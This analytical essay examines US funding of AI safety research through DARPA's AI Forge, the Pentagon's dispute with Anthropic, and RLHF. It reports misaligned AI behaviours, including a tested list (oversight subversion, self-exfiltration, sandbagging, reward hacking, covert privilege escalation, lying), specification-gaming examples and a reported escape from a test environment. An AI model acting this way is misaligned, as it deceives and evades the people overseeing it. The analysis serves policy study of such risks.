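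The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing in January 2026, describes control as keeping AI systems under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks "from adversaries such as China". The sentence in the action plan itself doesn't mention alignment, but DARPA defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to what most researchers mean by alignment, so the labels are a poor guide to what the money is for.

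The agenda was developed at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA invited eight frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models), chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA published the resulting list of 15 research challenges in June in its report *AI Forge*. Its accounts of the workshop mention no university researchers. The companies that make AI and the agencies that want to use it chose the questions, and DARPA then asked universities who could answer them.

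DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a non-binding request for information from universities, came out on 1 June 2026, the same day as the report, and gave them three weeks to reply. It required each university to send a single response, approved by a senior official, that described its staff and computers and ranked the three research areas by interest. DARPA presents the nearly 130 responses as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". But a response took eight pages at most and put the university on a list of possible recipients of federal money, so a call on another subject would probably have drawn similar numbers.

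In a letter to universities, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge said their responses would feed into a formal solicitation, which would end in a "Pitch Day" where teams present their ideas. The solicitation followed over the summer. The first cycle had closed by late August, according to *AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Its counter then showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. A second list of challenges appeared in the autumn, and GovSignals promised a new schedule for 23 October. By early December 2026, no award had been publicly announced.

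A gap of a few months between a call closing and a contract being signed is normal, so the lack of news doesn't suggest that the programme has failed. But the evidence so far shows only what the sponsors want, not what they have bought.

### Who chooses, who pays and who gets the results

A university team starts by sending a five-page abstract to Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme. Riverside passes it to a Governing Council, which chooses which teams will pitch and then which will get funding. A year later, the funded teams demonstrate their results to the council. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists thirteen government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and IARPA. Only the NSF and CAISI come from outside the military and the intelligence agencies. If the council's membership resembles the list of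 sponsors, future users of the research will make most of the choices.

DARPA's June call described projects worth between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher", lasting up to a year, with "several" awards annually. But the first solicitation capped each project at $1.5 million, including the university's overheads, which is enough to fund part of a professor's time and a few younger researchers.

The programme provides computing power on top of that. Teams estimate how much cloud computing or how many credits for using company models they need, and leave the cost out of their main budget. The computing power may be the most valuable part of the offer for universities. DARPA's press announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), quotes Marge on research that needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work, which neither companies nor universities can easily combine alone.

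How much the models help will depend on the kind of access researchers have. A researcher with ordinary paid access can send a model questions and read its answers, but can't examine its internal workings. That is enough for some of the 15 challenges, including one on diagnosing failures from the outside, but not for finding the internal mechanism behind a decision. Unless companies open their models further, teams working on that problem will have to use models whose parameters are public and hope that the findings apply to the companies' stronger models.

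Only American universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge, which excludes the national laboratories. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before they join the pitch. Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon, where several groups might have good proposals, gets the same single entry as a college with one interested professor. This spreads the money around the country, but universities will reject some of the best ideas before the council sees them.

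The rules on results are much more open. In the June call, DARPA said that teams should share their intellectual property with the other members of the forum, "preferably" under a liberal open-source licence, and told universities that objected to a shared arrangement not to respond. The later solicitation set a firmer expectation that projects use a permissive open-source licence, ideally Apache 2.0. A team that wants a different licence needs the government's approval and must choose one that is equally permissive. The work must also qualify as fundamental research, the US government's term for research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

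These rules keep most of the global benefit. A permissive licence lets anyone who obtains the code use, change and share it, including Chinese laboratories. But it doesn't by itself oblige a team to publish, and teams may build on older work that isn't open, as long as they disclose it. The June call also asked universities whether they could handle classified research, which suggests DARPA has not ruled out needing some. Still, the terms are about as generous to outsiders as a defence programme's are likely to be.

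The sponsors, however, don't describe foreigners as beneficiaries. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate involved, said the advances would benefit national security "and, ultimately, all Americans". Foreigners will gain because the licence lets them, but their gain doesn't appear to be part of the case for funding the programme.

### The first fifteen challenges

DARPA groups its challenges by technique, with five each under interpretability, control and robustness. They can instead be grouped by payoff. A challenge belongs under security if the problem starts with an attack on the system, and under oversight beyond human checking if the system's work is beyond what experts can judge. The rest belong under near-term reliability, because a competent person with enough time and good records could tell whether the system had done what its operators wanted. If a challenge has several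 payoffs, its group depends on the "driving question" DARPA puts at the top of it.

By this rule nine of the 15 are about near-term reliability, five are about security, and one is about oversight beyond human checking.

Four of the nine reliability challenges are in the interpretability group. DARPA wants methods that identify what inside a model causes a decision, so that operators can predict how it will behave under stress. Most present methods show only that some feature of the input was associated with the answer. DARPA also wants ways to trace failures that emerge only after a long series of steps, often far from their possible cause, and to explain why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions. Finally, it wants to automate explanation, because experts can't study every model by hand. This challenge takes account of a lesson from DARPA's own Explainable AI programme, that an automatic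 explainer may produce fluent but wrong accounts that lead people to trust the system more.

All five control challenges are also reliability problems. They are to get models to recognise when they are out of their depth and ask a person, record where each part of a system came from, set firm limits on what an agent may do, correct an agent while it is working, and design tests whose results predict performance in the field. A logistics officer would want all five solved for an agent that orders spare parts.

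The five security challenges continue the work of GARD and TrojAI under harder conditions. DARPA now believes that guaranteeing the integrity of training data collected from the whole internet is probably impossible, and asks for systems that stay dependable even if some of the data is bad. Other challenges deal with opponents, including automated ones, that learn from each attempt, and with groups of agents in which an enemy has compromised one member. The last is to develop measurements of robustness that a certifying official could rely on.

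The remaining security challenge concerns systems that keep learning after release, from data an enemy may be feeding them. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. The military has already decided that it needs such systems, because periodic retraining is too slow for a changing battlefield. The resulting research may well be useful to everyone, but the military's need settled in advance whether armed forces should use these systems at all. A funder concerned only with safety might have studied that question first.

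The remaining topic is how to evaluate AI systems that do science. Once such a system surpasses the experts, nobody may be able to tell quickly whether its hypothesis or experimental design is good, because proof may take years or the evidence may remain disputed. DARPA proposes combining expert judgement with AI evaluators, then testing whether those evaluators are reliable. This is a fairly direct example of the superhuman alignment problem, although DARPA lists it under interpretability and presents it as a way to speed up discovery.

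The count depends on how the challenges are classified. Three of the control challenges also deal with models whose learned goals differ from what their operators intended, or which behave differently when they recognise a test. These problems exist in present systems but get worse as people lose the ability to check the models. Counting all three as oversight would give six challenges on reliability, five on security and four on oversight. DARPA hopes the control research will prepare the ground for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". It may, but methods in this field don't always carry over, as TrojAI's teams found with their detectors.

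Even on the looser count, 11 of the 15 challenges mainly serve a buyer who wants current systems to work and survive attack, as the joint-product model would predict. The model would not have predicted that the buyer would also include a problem like evaluating superhuman science.

### The second list

The second, shorter list has nine challenges and adds a fourth group, assurance. The classification below is based on the challenges' titles and the question GovSignals gives for each group.

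| Main payoff | First cycle | Second cycle | Second-cycle challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term reliability | 9 of 15 | 5 of 9 | predicting failures; establishing their causes; keeping agents within authorised bounds; steering them as objectives change; keeping up the case for trusting a system over time |
| Security against an enemy | 5 of 15 | 2 of 9 | withstanding adaptive opponents; keeping AI secure and available through compromise and disruption |
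| Oversight beyond human checking | 1 of 15 | 2 of 9 | controlling automated research and development; verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise |

Oversight's share of the challenges has risen from 7% to 22%, but much of the increase comes from DARPA shortening the list to nine. If DARPA had kept just the one oversight challenge, the share would still have risen to 11%. The challenge on verifying science is the old interpretability challenge in a new group. Only the challenge on controlling automated research was added, and that topic had already appeared in June as an example in a passage on what might happen if an "AI scientist" went wrong.

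It is also the hardest of the nine to place, because the problem is reliability when an AI system runs thousands of routine experiments, each of which a chemist could repeat, but oversight when it improves other AI systems faster than anyone can follow. The control group's question is how to keep effective authority over agents as "automated AI capabilities grow", which suggests that the sponsors are at least partly thinking of the second, harder case. Readers who disagree with the placement can move it, which changes the second-cycle count to six, two and one.

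If the addition does mark a change, it could mean that the government has started to give weight to dangers that reach every country, and that its preference for reliability is weakening as a result. Or the government's own needs may have changed, so that problems that once looked remote now hinder things it wants to do. In that case, in terms of the joint-product condition, the government would be responding to a larger private benefit, and its concern for the rest of the world would be unchanged.

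The second explanation fits better. American agencies are putting large sums into AI that does science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year of the Genesis Mission, the government's effort to speed up research with AI. The University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team* (2026) describes one in which an autonomous platform will look for stronger and more heat-resistant materials for aircraft and nuclear uses. An agency that intends to build a reactor part from an alloy proposed by an AI system has a selfish reason to want the result verified, and that reason gets stronger as the AI becomes more capable than the engineers.

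A challenge with no present government use would be evidence for the other explanation. An example would be research on the goals of AI systems far more capable than any that an agency plans to deploy. Neither list seems to contain such a challenge, but this isn't conclusive, because the NSF and CAISI might pull the programme towards such challenges and motives are hard to infer from a page of titles.

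For the next few years the motive for funding this research may hardly matter, because the same research gets done, but it matters more for when the research starts. A government that buys oversight research out of need will buy it once it already has systems it struggles to oversee. That is soon enough for research that takes a year, but some basic research takes ten, and the government will have started that about nine years late.

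### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA argues that the 15 challenges need public money because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry concentrates on other things and leaves them underfunded. If this is wrong, AI Forge may be paying universities to do research that companies would have done anyway.

Some civilian customers probably want these things too, contrary to one version of the claim. Ten of the 15 driving questions don't mention national security or missions of any kind, and a hospital or a bank could adopt them unchanged. Any company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants to limit what the agent can do and to find out afterwards why it did what it did. If doubts about reliability are holding back the adoption of agents, as the Singapore Consensus reported, customers would presumably pay to have those doubts resolved.

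Some needs are specific to the military. An agent that works across several levels of classified information must not carry secrets from one level to another. Weapons systems may have to pass formal certification and act on partial information, faster than a human supervisor can follow. DARPA is probably right that the commercial market for meeting these needs is too small to attract much research. But they appear mostly as conditions on more general problems, and only a few of the challenges would disappear without them.

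DARPA's own statements are also hard to reconcile with the claim, because they assume an eventual commercial payoff. Its working hypothesis is that the research will speed up the adoption of AI "by industry and federal agencies". It wants to reduce the risk of these research directions until AI companies find them worth investing in. It also tells those companies that by joining they can gain credibility with national-security customers and help shape how future AI systems are verified.

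A better argument is that companies free-ride on one another's research, which DARPA hints at by calling the work "pre-competitive". An industry can therefore have strong demand for reliability and still do too little basic research on it. This also explains why DARPA insists on open licences. If others will benefit from the research anyway, a public funder loses little by giving the results away.

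ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* makes this case more directly. ARI is an advocacy group that wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act, so it has its own reasons to find a market failure. Its analyst Aaron Dorshow calls the science of assurance a collective good. He argues that fierce competition pushes companies to spend on more capable models, and that uncertain returns further discourage them from safety research. He cites medical research, where federal money increased the number of patents without displacing private investment. That is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because medicine has strong patents and AI research mostly doesn't.

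Dorshow's second reason for slow progress is that the research is very difficult. The title refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI sells agents, so it had a strong commercial reason to prevent this. The failure may mean that OpenAI spent too little on containment, or that nobody yet knows how to do it well enough, and the incident alone isn't enough to tell which.

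DARPA can remove the obstacle through AI Forge when research is held back by a lack of money. For problems that remain unsolved because they are difficult, the programme's value is in getting more people with different ideas to try, though a year is a short time for that.

The role of the eight companies is also ambiguous. They helped to write the list, which suggests that they care about the problems. But a company at such a workshop has a reason to nominate research it wants but would rather not pay for, which may include work it would eventually have done itself. DARPA gives no figures for what companies already spend on any of the 15 challenges, so the claim of neglect remains an assertion. It is most plausible for verifying science beyond human expertise, where results are furthest away, and least plausible for controlling agents that companies already sell.

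### How large the programme is likely to be

DARPA's call gives the size of a project but no total. If "several" awards means five to ten a year, the programme would cost between about $4 million (five projects at $750,000) and $30 million (ten at $3 million). Ten projects at the first cycle's cap would cost $15 million. Company models and cloud computing would add to the real value, perhaps considerably. The Pentagon's fiscal 2024 request for GARD, which covered a single problem, falls within that range.

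Other federal spending on AI and on university research is mostly larger.

| Programme | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | university research on dependable AI | roughly $4 million to $30 million a year, as estimated above |
| MURI, 2026 awards | basic research for defence, in many sciences | $150 million over five years |
| Genesis Mission call | using AI to speed up science | $293 million |
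| NSF cloud laboratories | laboratories that AI can operate remotely | up to $100 million |
| Open AI models for science | building the models | $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia |

These figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the one Genesis call is worth about ten times the highest estimate for a year of AI Forge. Washington is spending far more on using AI to produce scientific results than on learning how to check them. Safety research may cost less because it needs people more than laboratories, and the Genesis projects may do some checking of their own. Both points have some force, but they would have to explain a very large gap.

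According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), 20 teams will receive an average of $7.5 million each over five years through MURI, the Pentagon's long-running scheme for university research. That is $1.5 million a year, the same as the cap for a first-cycle AI Forge project. But MURI's five-year funding is better suited to risky research, because a team can spend its first two years on an approach that fails and still have time to try another.

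An AI Forge team has to demonstrate results to the Governing Council after twelve months. DARPA expects a new call about every six months, but a team can apply again only if its topic fits the new list and its university chooses its proposal over the others. Researchers will therefore prefer problems where a year's work produces something to show, such as a better record of what an agent did. Ways of checking science that no expert can judge are much less likely to be ready to demonstrate by then. The timetable, like the list of challenges, therefore favours near-term reliability, and a proposal on oversight could lose out even if the council wanted to fund it.

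## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military AI

People who expect armies to pay for safety research assume that an army that gains from reliable AI will insist on having it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is one of the few public tests of that assumption. When DARPA asks universities for research on dependable AI through AI Forge, the Pentagon gives up only money. It gives up more when reliability means waiting for a model or accepting limits on how soldiers use it. In early 2026, the Pentagon had to decide whether to make such concessions in negotiations with Anthropic, and it ended up declaring the company a security risk. The test is imperfect because the two sides were also arguing about surveillance and about who decides how the military uses what it buys.

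### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), sent his commanders a plan to make the armed forces "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race and required commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

The detailed orders favoured speed too. The Pentagon's AI office had to get new models to the troops within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when choosing suppliers. A new Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth also wanted to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes testing and certification. This might mean making tests easier to run, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation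 and fielding". Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The published criteria don't include failures, although the strategy's classified annex might.

The case for adopting AI quickly is serious. An army that waits for near-perfect software may lose to one that doesn't, and its soldiers will suffer for the delay. Some of the strategy concerns office work, such as giving commercial models to three million staff, where a person can often catch a bad answer. Hegseth also wanted feedback from operators within days, and a tool that keeps failing should rate poorly on how much it helps missions. If AI fails the way ordinary software does, using it widely and fixing it quickly is a reasonable way to make it reliable.

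It is hard to tell how much risk Hegseth was accepting, because the strategy doesn't define alignment. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a definition from the AI office's lexicon, where alignment measures whether models represent "human preferences or values". An officer who read that definition might think imperfect alignment means that a model has the wrong opinions, rather than that it attacks the wrong building.

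### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". The January strategy extended a similar demand to every AI supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

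The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the talks. On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable. But Hegseth would not let a supplier hold a veto, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either shut the company out as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

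Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

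Amodei objected to surveillance mostly because the government can legally buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would make this problem worse. In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic also raised a concern about reliability, which was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

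Anthropic's offer of joint research, which the Pentagon did not accept, is the most direct sign that the Pentagon turned down reliability, but it is weak evidence because the account comes only from Anthropic. The Pentagon may also have declined to work with a supplier it was quarrelling with, rather than declined the research itself. DARPA opened AI Forge to universities three months later. Anthropic's motives were also mixed. It told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", but a reputation for caution also helps it sell to businesses. Amodei gave no error rates for Claude in a weapon, so outsiders can't check his judgement of its reliability. But Anthropic was well placed to make that judgement because it trained the model, and it risked losing a large customer by doing so.

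### The government's case

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February, about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove its products. The designation normally guards against sabotage by an enemy, and according to Amodei, the government had never before applied it to an American company.

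Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He thought Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and he objected to running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused the company of wanting to approve operational decisions. According to Michael's later account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits.

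If that account is right, the objection is strong, because a commander needs to know before a mission what a tool will do and can't call a software company in the middle of it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank that backed the government, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". There is also a democratic argument, since Anthropic is unelected, while voters can remove a president and Congress can rewrite surveillance law.

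Some scientific research also supports Michael's worry about the black box. TrojAI's researchers found no way to be certain that a suspect model was clean, so anyone who buys a model must partly trust its maker. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, which covered a hearing in the case, quoted Judge Gregory Katsas on the concern that "the model is still unpredictable".

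But that concern applies to every supplier. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, and had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed systems. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model stays fixed and that the company can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it.

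Those tests show that the Pentagon does demand some reliability, but its response to Michael's memo is less encouraging. If hidden behaviour was the danger, the obvious remedy was tougher testing of every company's models, and the record contains no explanation of why existing tests would miss the problem. Instead, the Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier, and its competitor OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's models were more or less dependable in combat than Anthropic's. The Pentagon chose between the companies mainly on their terms and on whether it trusted them.

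### Two courts and a request for rehearing

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the case in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

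On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that it had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The main evidence was the government's own conduct, which Lin concluded was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In February Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April federal agencies began discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

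The Washington court, however, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, and that he had broken neither the law in question nor the Constitution.

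Much now depends on whether a supply-chain risk must involve an enemy. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. A defender of the ruling could answer that proving malice is a lot to ask of a buyer who can't see inside the product. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the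 executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the September ruling survives, the military may learn less about the weaknesses of its own tools. Suppliers usually know those weaknesses best, and a company that has watched Anthropic's treatment may hesitate to mention them. The effect could be small, because Hegseth called the concerns understandable and objected to the contractual limits. A company can still warn the Pentagon about a model and sell it the model.

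### How misalignment differs from unreliability

Hegseth's plan to field AI quickly and repair it in use will work only if AI fails the way older military software did. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second, which binary arithmetic can only approximate, so after about 100 hours of operation its clock was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen.

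The 1991 fault was in a program that people had written, so engineers could trace and correct it. As CNAS explains, failures like this led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software. A neural network has no human-written program for engineers to read, and it may learn an objective that nobody intended.

A more capable targeting system will make fewer mistakes if the original was too weak to tell a tank from a tractor, but if the original had learned to look for the wrong things, the more capable version will find more of them.

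Tests can also miss the fault, because the wrong objective may produce the right behaviour for as long as the test lasts. CNAS describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right, as it had learned to do. In another experiment, people judged through a camera whether a robotic arm had grasped an object, and the arm learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have succeeded. War is full of situations that developers did not anticipate, and an enemy will try to create more.

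The errors of a misaligned system are also more likely to compound, because they are all in the same direction. Suppose a logistics system is assigned 10,000 deliveries, 200 to each of 50 outposts, and 2% of them fail. If the failures are random, each outpost misses about four deliveries and copes. But if the system has learned to keep its average delivery time low by dropping the most remote outpost, that outpost gets nothing, and the failure rate is still 2%. An inspector who looked only at the failure rate could not tell the two systems apart.

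The distinction weakens the case for accepting imperfect alignment in exchange for speed. Fast feedback corrects errors that operators notice, but misalignment may stay hidden until conditions change. The speed argument still holds for drafting memos, where mistakes do little harm, but it is much weaker for "kill chain execution", one of the January strategy's intended uses for its AI agents.

CNAS expects the military to have a stronger incentive to care about alignment as AI improves. Until recently, AI systems were too weak for most important military work, so their alignment hardly limited their use. As they become more capable, commanders will want to give them more data and authority, and will hold back only if they don't trust the systems. The side that can rely on its systems would then have the advantage. This military version of the joint-product argument is plausible, but it is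 a forecast. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders still saw moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

### What the military could test for

The Pentagon already has principles that would justify a stronger demand. Its AI should be reliable, meaning it does its job dependably and doesn't do undesirable things. It should also be governable, so that people can switch it off when it misbehaves. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) argues that a model which hides misaligned goals is neither reliable nor governable, and recommends testing for at least eight behaviours.

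| Behaviour | What the model tries to do |
|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | disable whatever is monitoring it |
| Self-exfiltration | copy its own parameters to another computer |
| Sandbagging | perform badly on purpose |
| Sabotage | undermine a task or a system |
| Covert whistleblowing | report information without telling its user |
| Reward hacking | score well on a measure by gaming it |
| Covert privilege escalation | secretly use a tool that is off limits |
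| Intentional lying | misrepresent facts, including its own actions |

Agencies would decide before testing how much of each behaviour they could tolerate, which for warfighting might be none. Pistillo and Stix would write these limits into contracts for prototypes, so that a company whose model failed would not get the larger production contract. They draw on the experience of Apollo Research, which does this kind of testing and would gain from demand for it. They acknowledge that no existing test can establish that a model is reliable, and that testers can only look for signs that it isn't.

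They also point out that models built for classified use will probably never reach the public, so outside researchers won't be able to find faults the government has missed. The military therefore has more reason to test these models than a bank has to test a commercial one.

CNAS wants the Pentagon to treat alignment as a separate question from general reliability when it buys or tests AI. It asks whether the safeguards around a model would contain it if it worked against its operators. It also asks whether military settings themselves make misbehaviour more likely, a question few researchers have studied. CNAS warns buyers against rejecting every model whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, because this may lead developers to train the reasoning to look harmless without changing the model's behaviour.

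CNAS also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's and a single fault can't affect everything. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon left itself fewer models to choose from.

### Congress and the testing office

Congress has asked for more than Hegseth did in his strategy. According to CNAS, section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard methods for assessing AI models. Section 1535 sets up a committee of senior officials to write policy for advanced AI. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them, including commercial models for classified networks.

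These duties are in statute, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But a duty to have an assessment framework doesn't determine how reliable a model has to be. The Pentagon could meet that duty with a weak framework, and the people who write the framework will work for officials whose monthly reports measure speed.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to check the results. Its independent testing office, DOT&E, judges weapons separately from the programmes that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services do much of their own testing, so the Pentagon's overall capacity to test weapons may have fallen by much less than half. But a service that has promised to field a system quickly has a reason to judge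 it leniently, and an independent office exists to correct for that.

The Pentagon's demand for reliability therefore varies across the institution. DARPA asks for research whose benefits are some years away, and Congress asks for standards. The officials who buy and field AI are accountable for how fast it arrives, and that speed competes directly with reliability. The joint-product condition treats the government as a single buyer weighing a project's private benefit against its price, but a real government has several buyers. On this evidence, those with the most immediate use for reliable AI seem the least willing to wait for it.

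### Whose intentions does an aligned system serve?

Alignment means serving the intentions of a system's developers or users, which is ambiguous when the two want different things, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. The same model could have been aligned with Anthropic but misaligned with the Pentagon. Pistillo and Stix foresaw this kind of conflict in 2025, noting that a developer's privacy rules might clash with a government's wish to use the model for intelligence work.

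Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armies sometimes need them to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help kill people. CNAS considers this a harder form of alignment because the model has to do these things when authorised but not otherwise.

An army that could make a model do what its commanders wanted would have fewer accidents, but this control would also make an unjust war or an illegal surveillance programme easier to run. A private benefit to the funding state could therefore harm foreigners or many of the state's own citizens, who paid for the research.

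*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) extends the argument beyond the military. Developers can filter a model's training data, train it to prefer some answers over others, and block particular outputs during use. The same methods that can keep a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also keep it from describing a massacre that a government wants forgotten. Ball and Hackemann cite Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, whose politics shifted after apparent changes to its standing instructions. Some of those changes also led it to praise Hitler, so this kind of control can be both powerful and crude.

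Their examples show that governments and owners already use alignment methods in this way. It is less clear how much the danger would grow with further alignment research, since a state can also ban foreign models or block words from a list. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments have such alternatives.

They don't want alignment research to stop, because the same control prevents accidents. A model that obeys nobody reliably doesn't protect people from a bad government, and it is dangerous even under a good one. A drone swarm that ignores an order to return can kill civilians on either side and break a ceasefire that both governments wanted. As AI systems act with less supervision, the harm from such failures grows. This is a convincing reason to want AI to be controllable even when an army one doesn't trust is using it, at least if that army would otherwise probably use uncontrollable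 AI. It is less convincing if the army would otherwise not deploy AI at all. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because they don't yet work well enough, so research that made them reliable would remove his objection.

Keeping a model under its operator's control also leaves open who should limit the operator. Anthropic tried to set limits by contract, and the Pentagon replied that only the law may do so. A third possibility is to build some limits into the model, so that it refuses certain orders as a soldier can refuse an illegal one. But commanders would then face the uncertainty that Michael complained about, and developers would have to decide in advance which orders are illegal. The list of behaviours to test for raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A model that secretly reports its user to outsiders fails the army's test, but a citizen whom the user is illegally surveilling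 might welcome the report.

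## Human feedback, a safety method that became a product

The Pentagon and Anthropic could argue about which orders Claude should follow because Claude follows orders reasonably well. A language model that has only had its main training doesn't follow orders well, because it has only learned to predict the next piece of text. Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed RLHF, and AI companies adopted it because it improved their products. It is probably the best example so far of safety research with a large private benefit, but its benefit to everyone else is much harder to establish.

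### How people's judgements train a model

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. This works well when the reward is easy to specify, such as the score in a video game. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. A robot trained on a rough formula may satisfy it in ways its owner would hate. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this difficulty to fears that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values.

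The researchers let people choose between examples. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the program then trained on the reward model's scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, because the reward model could score the rest.

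The reward model gives each example a score, r. It turns two scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 73%. The training error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the odds of a win.

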